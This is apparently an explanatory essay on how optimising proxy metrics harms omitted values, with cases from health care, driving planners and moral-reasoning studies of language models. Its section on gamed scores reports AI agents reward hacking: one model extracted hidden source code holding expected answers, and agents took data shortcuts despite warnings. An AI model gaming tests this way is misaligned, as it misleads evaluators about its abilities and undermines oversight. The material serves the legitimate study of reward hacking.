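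*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out what happens to the things a metric leaves out. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and prefer more of each, other things being equal. A robot receives a metric that counts only some of these attributes and rises with each one it counts. Raising any attribute uses part of a limited resource and leaves less for the others, and each attribute has a minimum below which it cannot fall. The robot keeps changing the world until its score is as high as these limits allow, or as close to that as it can get.

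The first theorem states that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could increase its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resource to raise one that the metric includes, so the state would not be final.

For example, suppose true value is √*x* + √*y*, where *x* and *y* are non-negative and share a budget of 10 units. The metric counts only *x*.

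| *x* (the metric) | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At *x* = 1, a small addition to *x* is worth three times as much as the same amount of *y*, so the robot does good by moving resources from *y* to *x*. After *x* = 5, each move does more harm than good, and beyond *x* = 9 people are worse off than at the start. The metric rises throughout, so nobody watching only the metric could tell when the benefit had turned into harm.

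The first theorem does not imply that the final state is bad. If true value were 3*x* + *y*, putting everything into *x* would be best. True value falls in the example because each extra unit of *x* matters less than the one before, while each lost unit of *y* matters more.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can exceed any limit. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the example, the damage stops at 3.16 because *y* cannot go below zero.

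Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. True value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the metric counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The researchers tried every pair of attributes as the metric, and optimising each pair eventually left people worse off than at the start.

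### Which assumptions a narrow task can escape

Designers of a narrow system can make several of these assumptions false. The most important is that the omitted attributes compete with the counted ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, a suitable metric over the rest tracks true value exactly. Impact penalties are meant to keep the omitted attributes roughly unchanged, though a chess program does not need such penalties.

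The theorem also assumes that the robot can keep making small trades. The invented ambulance program has only three options per call, so it cannot keep exchanging a little more of one patient's pain for a slightly lower risk of death elsewhere. But a policy applied over a year of calls allows many such trades, and a program that counted only deaths could leave patients in pain whenever this reduced the risk of death even slightly.

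The designers in the example could also cap the metric. If they gave credit for *x* only up to 5, the robot would gain nothing by going further. Alternatively, they could raise the minimum for *y* to 3 as a hard constraint. The robot would then stop at *x* = 7, where true value is 4.38, still higher than at the start. Both fixes require the designers to know roughly how much *y* matters, so they work only for omissions that somebody has noticed.

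### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy score can never reduce true value. They call a proxy hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but has lower true value.

In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms matter equally, a proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe, because it never ranks a worse combination above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts every room as 1 is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are actually worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, which is worth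 more than both together.

These combinations are all fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can choose any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as true value does or give them all the same score.

This is so restrictive because the proxy must also rank mixtures of policies correctly. Suppose three policies have true values of 1, 0.6 and 0, and proxy scores of 1, 0.3 and 0. Both measures rank them in the same order. Now add a policy that follows the best one 45 per cent of the time and the worst one otherwise. It gets 0.45 on both measures, which puts it above the middle policy on the proxy but below it on true value. To rule out every such reversal, the proxy has to place each policy at the same relative distance between worst and best as true value does, which makes it true value on another scale. Considering only near-best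 policies does not help, because the same kind of mixtures exist among them.

A narrow system can escape this result if it has a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two of these policies behave differently, some proxy that simplifies the true objective or otherwise differs from it is unhackable on that list. But they do not prove that the proxy a designer chooses will be unhackable, and in the cleaning example one wrong weight made the proxy hackable. They also warn that a narrow task's metric will be hackable if we treat it as a proxy for human values in general. That warning assumes the system can choose from a very wide range of policies, which is a good reason to restrict the range.

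Their definition is deliberately strict, and they note that a hackable proxy may never be hacked, because the search may not find the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical test. The proxy must correlate with true value under some base policy, such as existing practice, and hacking occurs only if the optimised policy achieves less true value than the base. If the base in the earlier example is *x* = 1, ending at *x* = 8 would be an overshoot, while ending at *x* = 10 would be hacking. A health service deciding whether to replace its dispatchers' current practice needs this comparison with the base.

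Even a nearly correct proxy can fail badly when optimised. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case where the proxy gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate stage before the goal. The reward for reaching the goal is much larger, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an unrewarding state. It therefore gets a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate stage indefinitely.

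### Medical cost as a proxy for need

One of the clearest proxy failures in health care occurred without any search for loopholes. American health systems use software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they were above the 97th percentile of risk, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

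The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. At the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 per cent, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The bias came from using cost to represent illness, so a more accurate cost model would have reproduced it. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which the researchers attribute to unequal access to care and to differences in how the health system treats Black patients.

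To estimate the size of the racial disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation relied on patients' actual later health, which is not available when a program selects patients. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the share was 14.1 per cent with a model that predicted total cost and 26.7 per cent with one that predicted chronic conditions.

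The second model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the cost model, so an insurer that only wanted to control spending might still prefer the cost model. Need is also a proxy for benefit. The health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, whereas the UK's liver scheme is meant to predict benefit directly.

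Review by doctors raised the share of Black patients among those enrolled only slightly, to 19.2 per cent from 18.3 per cent in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each score band. Changing the prediction target reduced the bias much more. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. With this index, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84 per cent, from 48,772 to 7,758.

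According to slides from a 2023 symposium, published by the American insurer SCAN Health Plan, such tools reach 150 to 200 million US patients a year, and the product in the study reaches 70 million. These figures don't show how many of the tools still predict cost, so a hospital would need to ask its supplier what its software predicts.

### Gamed scores in AI systems

AI agents that write and run code have many more ways to raise a score than a program that ranks patients does. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating.

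| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of competing models. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

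In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested the same tendency under controlled conditions. They gave seven agents tables of data and asked them to maximise their score on a public test set. In one task, the public set contained the same entities, such as users or devices, as the training data, so an agent could look up an entity's earlier values instead of learning how its features related to the target. This raised the public score but was useless on a hidden test set of new entities.

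AI judges classified 57.1 per cent of the runs as reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the intended task. The rate was 82.5 per cent on the task with repeated entities, but 16.3 per cent on a task where the data were pure noise and an honest agent could do no better than chance.

In half the runs, the instructions did not mention valid methods, so an agent that took the shortcut was arguably doing what it had been asked to do. The other half are stronger evidence because their instructions included a warning against such shortcuts. The shortcut rate in those runs was still 54.0 per cent, only 6.2 points lower than without the warning. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took the shortcut slightly more often when warned.

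*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with several steps and found much lower rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never exploited a shortcut, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same basic design and initial training as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning encourages gaming, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

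*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining exploit rates into one figure, because they cover different kinds of exploit and depend on the task and the software around the model. The results are good evidence that capable systems often find gaps in a metric, but they don't show how often a health service's own program would do so.

### What the remedies cost

The most obvious remedy is a broader metric. Suppose true value is √*x* + √*y* + √*z*, and *x*, *y* and *z* must sum to 12, so the highest possible value is 6. Optimising *x* alone gives a true value of 3.46, and optimising √*x* + √*y* gives 4.90. The broader metric is much better, but *z* still falls to zero. Each added variable also needs data and an agreed weight.

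More detailed feedback can also help. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compared a proxy that learned from an expert model's written comments with one that learned only from its numerical scores. Training against the scores-only proxy stopped helping within 200 steps in every round, even though the researchers kept updating the proxy. Another option is to combine several proxies, which *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) justifies theoretically. This helps when their errors differ, but ten models that all predict medical cost would share the same bias.

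Designers can also close known loopholes. Thaman reduced exploits by 87.7 per cent through simple changes to the test environment, such as removing a folder that held the answers, without lowering the task success rate. Such changes are worth making, but they do little about loopholes that nobody has found, and models that rarely used exploits on the standard tasks used them more often on harder ones.

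Instead of repairing the metric, designers can limit how hard the system optimises it. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers for this purpose in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the choices human dispatchers make. It ranks the actions by the metric and samples from the top fraction *q* of the distribution. For any action *a*,

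probability that the quantilizer picks *a* ≤ (probability of *a* in the base distribution) / *q*

Suppose one plan in a thousand gets the highest score by exploiting a fault in the metric, with disastrous results. A program that maximises the score always chooses it. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10 per cent chooses it 1 per cent of the time. If the plans' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the quantilizer's average score is 0.95, compared with nearly 1 for the maximiser. Sampling from the top 1 per cent raises the average to 0.995 but also raises the risk of disaster to 10 per cent.

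If each decision has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 500 decisions is more than 99 per cent. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where the trusted distribution would come from. Past decisions are an obvious source, but they may contain the faults the program was meant to correct.

A quantilizer has little to offer when there are only two good options. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition that covers this case by splitting the probability of the action at the cut-off. Suppose dispatchers have chosen A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, and the program ranks B higher. Sampling from the top half would send the ambulance to B 80 per cent of the time and to A 20 per cent. The service would save fewer lives in expectation, and a patient could fairly ask why the choice was left to chance.

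*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that general limits on the amount of optimisation would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. That paper is about highly capable general systems, and the loss could be smaller in a narrow task where people already make good decisions. Weaker limits preserve more performance but let the proxy's errors have a larger effect. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that, for language models penalised for drifting from their original behaviour, this effect grows exponentially as designers reduce the penalty.

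Early stopping helps only if training improves the model before it starts to make it worse. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers trained a language model to give medical answers that scored well on a checklist. A more trustworthy score, measured on different health questions, peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps, then declined while the checklist score climbed to 72 per cent. Stopping at step 240 would have kept most of the benefit. But in *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy fell from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 while its proxy reward rose. That test used only 84 questions, so the figures are rough, but training past the first checkpoint apparently only made the model less accurate.

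Finding the turning point requires measuring true value during training, which may be slow or expensive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot may do arbitrary damage for a tiny gain in its score, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately, which achieves nothing. They get a better result by assuming that the robot wastes no resources and people regularly revise its metric to count whatever matters most at the time. In the two-attribute example, people would let the robot raise *x* until both attributes reached 5, then stop it. This approach requires the robot to change things slowly enough for people to keep up.

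Outcome audits compare a program's choices with the results people want. They can reveal an error that nobody suspected, as happened when medical costs were used to measure need, but only after the program has affected patients. Obermeyer and colleagues needed the program's scores, insurance claims and health records for the same people, and outside researchers rarely get such access to commercial software. Auditors also have to choose what to measure. A count of chronic conditions reflects need better than cost does, but it treats mild and severe cases of the same illness alike.

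An audit measure also becomes less useful once a program optimises it. The hidden data in Prasad and colleagues' experiment exposed the shortcuts because the agents had no access to that data. If a health service starts training its program on the outcome it used for last year's audit, it will need a different outcome for this year's audit.

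## Choosing when values conflict or the calculation is close

A metric that counts more values is more complete, but the program then needs a rule for choosing between options that are good in different ways. In a hypothetical example, an ambulance service scores four dispatch policies from 0 to 10 on lives saved, pain relief and coverage of remote villages.

| Policy | Lives saved | Pain relief | Village coverage | Total | Lowest score |
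|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 3 |

Four common rules lead to four different policies. A weighted sum with equal weights leads to policy 1. Maximin, which picks the policy whose lowest score is highest, leads to policy 2. Strict priority for lives, which uses the other scores only to break ties in lives saved, leads to policy 3. Maximising the total under a hard constraint that village coverage be at least 3 leads to policy 4.

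No choice of weights can make policy 4 score higher than both policy 1 and policy 2. The average scores of policies 1 and 2 are 7, 6.5 and 3, which are at least as good as policy 4's on every value, so policy 4's weighted total can't exceed the average of their totals. Designers who think policy 4 is the right compromise need a constraint or some other rule to select it.

Maximin has a different fault because it compares policies only by their lowest scores. A policy with 10 for lives, 10 for pain relief and 4 for villages would lose to policy 2. It also treats a 5 for pain relief and a 5 for coverage as equally bad.

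Under strict priority, lower-ranked values hardly ever affect the choice, because predicted scores are rarely exactly equal. Designers might treat small differences as ties, but this can leave the program with no best option. Suppose options J, K and L score 8.0, 7.6 and 7.2 for lives and 1, 2 and 3 for pain relief, and the program ignores differences in lives of up to 0.5. K then beats J on pain relief, and L beats K in the same way. But J beats L, because their scores for lives differ by 0.8.

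### A planner for self-driving cars

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; journal version 2023) uses elements of all four rules in a planner for self-driving cars. The planner generates many trajectories (possible paths with speeds) and estimates the risk each poses to every nearby road user. It then picks one and repeats the process at the next time step.

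Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is, which gives the probability. Harm depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the planner estimates this as

Δv = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² – 2 × *v*_A × *v*_B × cos α)

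where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions. The square root is their speed relative to each other. If a car of 1,500 kilograms hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with her bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the formula gives 9.4 metres per second for the cyclist and 0.6 for the car.

The model converts this figure and the area of impact into a harm score between 0 and 1, using curves fitted to US crash records, with separate curves for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. It deliberately leaves out age, gender and quality of life, so unlike a metric based on life-years, it gives everyone's injuries the same value. Each road user's risk on a trajectory is the highest product of probability and harm at any moment along it.

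The planner combines these risks in a weighted sum of four terms:

- the average risk to all road users
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users
- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable
- a deduction for risk to people who are responsible for the danger, such as a driver who breaks a traffic rule

In normal driving, the planner adds costs for slow progress and discomfort to the risk cost. It rules out any trajectory, such as a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre, that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless every alternative also exceeds it. In that case, the planner ignores progress and comfort and chooses the trajectory with the lowest risk cost, so the car always has a trajectory to follow.

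The equality term can conflict with the average-risk term. In this invented example, a car passes a cyclist. The weights are equal, and the other terms are the same for all three trajectories.

| Trajectory | Risk to car | Risk to cyclist | Average | Difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.070 |
| Wide pass | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
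| Riskier close pass | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |

The planner chooses the wide pass, which seems right because the car accepts slightly more total risk in order to share it more equally. But if oncoming traffic blocks the wide pass, the planner prefers the riskier close pass to the ordinary one, although it endangers the people in the car without making the cyclist any safer. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. With two road users, the problem arises whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk. Designers could prevent it by first removing any trajectory that is worse for somebody than another available trajectory and no better for anyone else.

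The 2022 version of the responsibility formula divides the average-risk term by the number of road users but does not divide the responsibility term. Taken literally, with four road users and a responsibility score of 0.5, a careless driver's risk would have a weight of 0.25 – 0.5 = –0.25, so the planner would rate a plan higher for putting him at more risk. Geisslinger and colleagues say that their weighting prevents this, so they presumably intended to divide both terms.

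The researchers tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish version, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard version, which ignored risk. They left out the responsibility principle because the other road users did not react to the car, and they gave the remaining principles equal weight. They compared the 100 highest risks in each group of road users. The car faced about the same risk with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, but risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were significantly lower.

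The simulated accidents supported this less clearly, because the ethical and selfish planners did similar amounts of harm to people outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents. They leave the weights and the cap for society to decide.

### Planners since 2023

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, reused the harm model and the first three terms to train a driving agent by reinforcement learning. The agent maximised ordinary driving rewards while keeping its expected ethical cost below a limit. Dangerous moments are rare in traffic data, so the training replayed them more often. The researchers tested it on 75 recorded traffic scenarios that it had not met in training. These are the average risks at the strictest limit:

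| Agent | Risk to others | Risk to car |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no ethical cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Ethical cost subtracted from the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Limit on ethical cost, no extra replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Limit on the car's own risk, with extra replay | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Limit on ethical cost, with extra replay | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Limiting only the car's own risk achieved about nine-tenths of the reduction in risk to others, because a crash usually endangers both sides. The remaining difference, between 0.099 and 0.071, is small compared with the variation between scenarios. Without the extra replay, the constraint and the penalty did about equally well, so the table gives little support to the idea that a constraint is inherently safer. Only the full version stayed within the loosest limit during training, so a learning system can exceed a limit even when it is part of the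 system's objective.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise the 2023 planner for estimating every risk from the car's own perspective. The car's path is less predictable to a driver who has the car in her blind spot than to the car's planner. They simulated 683 scenarios with planners that minimised risk from the car's perspective, from other road users' perspectives, or from both. Compared with the planner that used only the car's perspective, the one that used both raised the car's own risk by 7.45 to 8.71 per cent and reduced the risk to others by 8.4 to 22.28 per cent. The planner that used only the others' perspectives produced the highest total risk, because it put so much risk on the car.

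The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and the simulated drivers did not react to the car. The percentages therefore measure changes in estimated risk and are weak evidence about crashes. Tolksdorf and colleagues also cite a published objection that the 2023 planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles may directly conflict, as equality and average risk do in the close pass.

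### The case against a single ranking

All of these planners reduce their values to a ranking in which any two options can be compared. Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have such a ranking, because no complete and consistent ranking can satisfy all of our firm moral convictions. His simplest example is a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which shows that no such ranking can meet four plausible requirements for comparing populations.

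Suppose we start with a very happy population, make everyone in it slightly happier, and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. One requirement is that this does not make things worse. Suppose we then share wellbeing equally, at a level still barely worth living. A second requirement, to dislike inequality, implies that the result is at least as good, provided that enough people were added. Finally, we make everybody a little happier, which a third requirement counts as an improvement. The final population must therefore be better than the first. But a fourth requirement is that some very happy population is at least as good as any population of people with lives barely worth living. If we started with that very happy population, the four requirements contradict each other.

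Eckersley recommends making the system uncertain about which outcomes are better. The system could treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. When requirements rank outcomes in a cycle, this approach must leave at least two of those requirements uncertain. If only one were uncertain, the others would form a chain that settles it. Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to different rankings.

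He proves a limit on how much the second approach can achieve, and the proof can be short. Suppose *k* requirements cannot all hold, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the correct ranking violates requirement *i*. Every ranking violates at least one requirement, so the probability that some requirement fails is 1. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

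*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ ≥ 1

If every term were below 1/*k*, the sum would be below 1, so at least one requirement has a 1/*k* or greater probability of being violated. For the four requirements above, 1/*k* is 25 per cent.

The bound can be exact. Suppose the requirements are that X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY each violate one requirement, so giving each ranking a probability of one third gives each requirement a one-third chance of being violated. These chances sum to 1, the same total as if the system adopted XYZ outright and always violated the last requirement, so uncertainty spreads the violations across the requirements without reducing the total. Eckersley thinks this is an improvement because the system does not consistently sacrifice the same principle, but that may not reassure the people affected by a particular decision.

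### Conflicts in small systems

Eckersley calls it "small-scale evasion" to say that paradoxes about enormous populations do not concern designers of narrow systems. He accepts that the stakes are lower, but argues that bureaucracies and decision-support systems already face the same tensions, and that small decisions can easily violate principles we want respected. He says asking people for feedback helps, but people overlook principles too, and a series of their decisions can have bad consequences.

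His reply needs more argument when it is applied to the population theorems. Two of the four requirements compare populations of different sizes, and the paradox cannot arise without those two. If the number of people is fixed at *n*, average wellbeing is total wellbeing divided by *n*, so the average and the total rank every option identically. A dispatch program choosing between two existing patients affects how long they live, but within its horizon it does not choose how many people will ever exist. A fertility clinic's program might, so restricting a program to a narrow domain is not enough to avoid the problem.

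Conflicts over fairness, however, can occur with a fixed population. Eckersley cites two results from 2017, one by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan and one by Alexandra Chouldechova. Suppose a program flags defendants who are likely to reoffend, and its designers want three things to be equal across two groups: the share of flags that are correct, the share of reoffenders the program misses, and the share of people who would not reoffend that it flags. Suppose also that it achieves the first two.

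| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20% | 5% |

A person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group 1. This follows from the arithmetic:

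share of non-reoffenders flagged = *r* / (1 – *r*) × (1 – *c*) / *c* × (1 – *m*)

where *r* is the share of the group who would reoffend, *c* is the share of flags that are correct, and *m* is the share of reoffenders missed. If *c* and *m* are equal across groups but *r* is not, the left-hand side must differ too, unless every flag is correct or the program catches no reoffenders. Kleinberg and his co-authors proved a similar result for risk scores. A score cannot both mean the same thing in each group and have equal averages across groups, among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders, unless prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

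Some of these theorems therefore don't apply to narrow systems, but the general problem does. Narrow systems can still use a complete ranking. A court system could openly decide that one kind of equality matters most and rank policies accordingly, just as a health service decides how to value a life-year, but it could not truthfully claim that the program was fair in all three ways.

### Deferring a close decision

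Eckersley lists several things a system can do when it has no clear preference, including doing nothing, choosing at random, searching for a better option and asking a person, and calls none of them ideal. For a system that estimates how likely each option is to be best, he suggests taking the most likely one only if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise asking for supervision.

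The hypothetical ambulance program could be allowed to choose an option only when that option leads by a set margin, measured in lives. B leads by 0.01, so if the service requires a lead of at least 0.03, the decision passes to a dispatcher or to a fixed rule, such as sending the ambulance to whoever called first.

The confidence a lead deserves depends on the likely error in the estimate. If that error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02 lives, a lead of 0.01 means a 69 per cent chance that B is really better, and a lead of 0.03 means a 93 per cent chance. But the margin protects only against errors that the designers have allowed for. Before the program counted the loss of coverage, A led by 0.05. That lead would have cleared the margin, and the program would have sent the ambulance to A without asking anybody.

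Asking a person also takes time. A dispatcher who always knew which patient would benefit more would overrule the choice of B in 31 per cent of such cases, but the average gain over all of them would be only 0.004 lives, because A's true advantage is usually small when it exists. If each minute's delay reduces the 0.15 lives gained at B by 2 per cent, or 0.003 lives, she has to answer within about 80 seconds for asking her to be worthwhile. If the standard deviation were 0.1, asking her would gain an average of 0.035 lives before accounting for delay, enough to justify waiting more than eleven minutes.

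A small difference between the estimated outcomes of two options is a poor reason by itself for a program to defer to a human dispatcher. When the options really are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one does little harm, and the program may as well take the one with the higher estimate. Deferral is more useful when the estimates are very uncertain and the dispatcher has information the program lacks, such as a caller's tone of voice, or when the options differ on a value that the metric omits.

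The fixed rule avoids the delay, and callers cannot influence it by exaggerating their symptoms. If A and B are equally likely to have called first, following call order saves an average of 0.005 fewer lives per decision than always choosing B. A service might accept that loss for a rule that patients can understand, though the expected loss over a thousand such decisions would be five lives.

Supervision also fails if people approve whatever the program suggests. Eckersley is particularly worried about decision-support tools that people tend not to question. With the smaller error, about 31 of every 100 deferred recommendations would be wrong, so a dispatcher who overruled only five could correct at most five of them, and all 100 patients would have waited for her answer. The service could show dispatchers the two cases without a recommendation and check how often their choices differ from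 the program's. If they almost never differ, deferring to dispatchers delays help and rarely changes the decision.

### Hard constraints

A constraint can forbid a kind of act, such as killing a hospital visitor for his organs, without anyone having to predict how the public would react. It also makes a system easier to predict and inspect. For example, an auditor can check whether a program ever sent an ambulance outside its district without knowing what risks the program had estimated.

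Constraints can also shorten the search. If a plan can be any combination of one or more of ten actions, banning three of them cuts the number of possible plans from 1,023 to 127. This works only if the program can apply the ban to individual actions before it builds the plans. Stenseke also finds that rule-based ethics has intractable problems of its own.

Rules can also conflict. If two patients are at risk of death and only one ambulance is available, the rule "Never leave a patient at risk of death without an ambulance" excludes every option. Designers then need to rank the rules or provide a fallback, such as the driving planner's levels.

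D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, points out that a ban on any act with some chance of causing serious harm would stop a system from acting, because almost every act has such a chance. An ambulance, for example, might hit a pedestrian on any journey. Banning only acts above a certain probability of harm avoids this, but any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and it gives the system no way to choose between two forbidden acts. A system that must cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction needs to be able to choose the thousand deaths.

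A threshold for single acts can also permit a dangerous policy, because small risks add up over many acts. The service would therefore also need a limit for the whole policy.

D'Alessandro mainly argues that deontology would not necessarily make a powerful AI safe. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit, and stronger than the reasons against allowing harm. Because ordinary actions change who is born, and those people will suffer as well as flourish, a strict reading of these principles implies that an agent should do as little as possible.

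The asymmetry makes the decision depend on effects that an expected-utility calculation can ignore. Suppose a dispatch has an equal chance of distant effects worth +5 and –5 lives. Their expected value is zero. If harms count ten times as much as benefits, the expected value becomes 0.5 × 5 – 0.5 × 50 = –22.5, which far outweighs any benefit to the ambulance's patient. D'Alessandro thinks a good reply is that causing harm is not worse than allowing it when the act does not raise anyone's prior risk of being harmed. But he warns that an AI without human common sense might act on the stricter view, and might even disable people to stop them from using it to create more lives.

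That danger arises only in a system with very wide options and an unlimited horizon. D'Alessandro accepts that moral rules may be useful in more specialised systems, for example to reduce deceptive speech by chatbots. A constraint for a dispatch program can be much simpler than a moral theory, because it only has to cover acts the program can perform and effects within its horizon. Probability and conflicts between rules still cause trouble, so most narrow systems will need a way to rank the options their constraints allow, and a plan for when the constraints allow none.

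### Rules and outcomes in language models

A language model can make moral choices even if no one has written down how it should combine values. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) studied the reasons such models give for their choices. They wrote 640 short dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups had one to five members and varied in gender, age, social status and fitness.

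Another model sorted the stated reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist (such as "save the most lives") and eight deontological (such as "treat everyone equally"). The researchers subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones, so a score of 1 means all the reasons were consequentialist and –1 means all were deontological. Choosing the larger group would save extra lives, and the researchers also measured how many of those lives the models saved.

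| Instruction | Consequentialist minus deontological reasons | Share of possible extra lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Reason first, then decide | 0.052 | 0.792 |
| Decide first, then explain | 0.230 | 0.641 |

Models gave relatively more deontological reasons when they reasoned before deciding, but the paper's summary overstates this by calling that reasoning mainly deontological. The average of 0.052 is very slightly consequentialist. Models also saved more lives when they reasoned first, so the kind of reason a model gives is a poor guide to its choices. This may be partly due to how the reasons were classified, since models that often appealed to equality also tended to save the larger group, perhaps because counting lives depends on treating each one as equal.

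The models' reasons also varied with the dilemma, and were more deontological when the groups were the same size and more consequentialist when one was larger. When the models reasoned first, the score was 0.364 for dilemmas about age and –0.143 for dilemmas about gender.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their written reasons may not reflect how they reached a decision. If a model refused to choose, Samway and colleagues asked again, for up to ten attempts, so the results do not show when a model would defer if allowed. But changing the order of the instructions was enough to change the average outcome, which is a good reason not to rely on a model's apparent moral theory as a constraint. A service using such a model for dispatch would do better to enforce its constraints in separate software that can block the model's choice.
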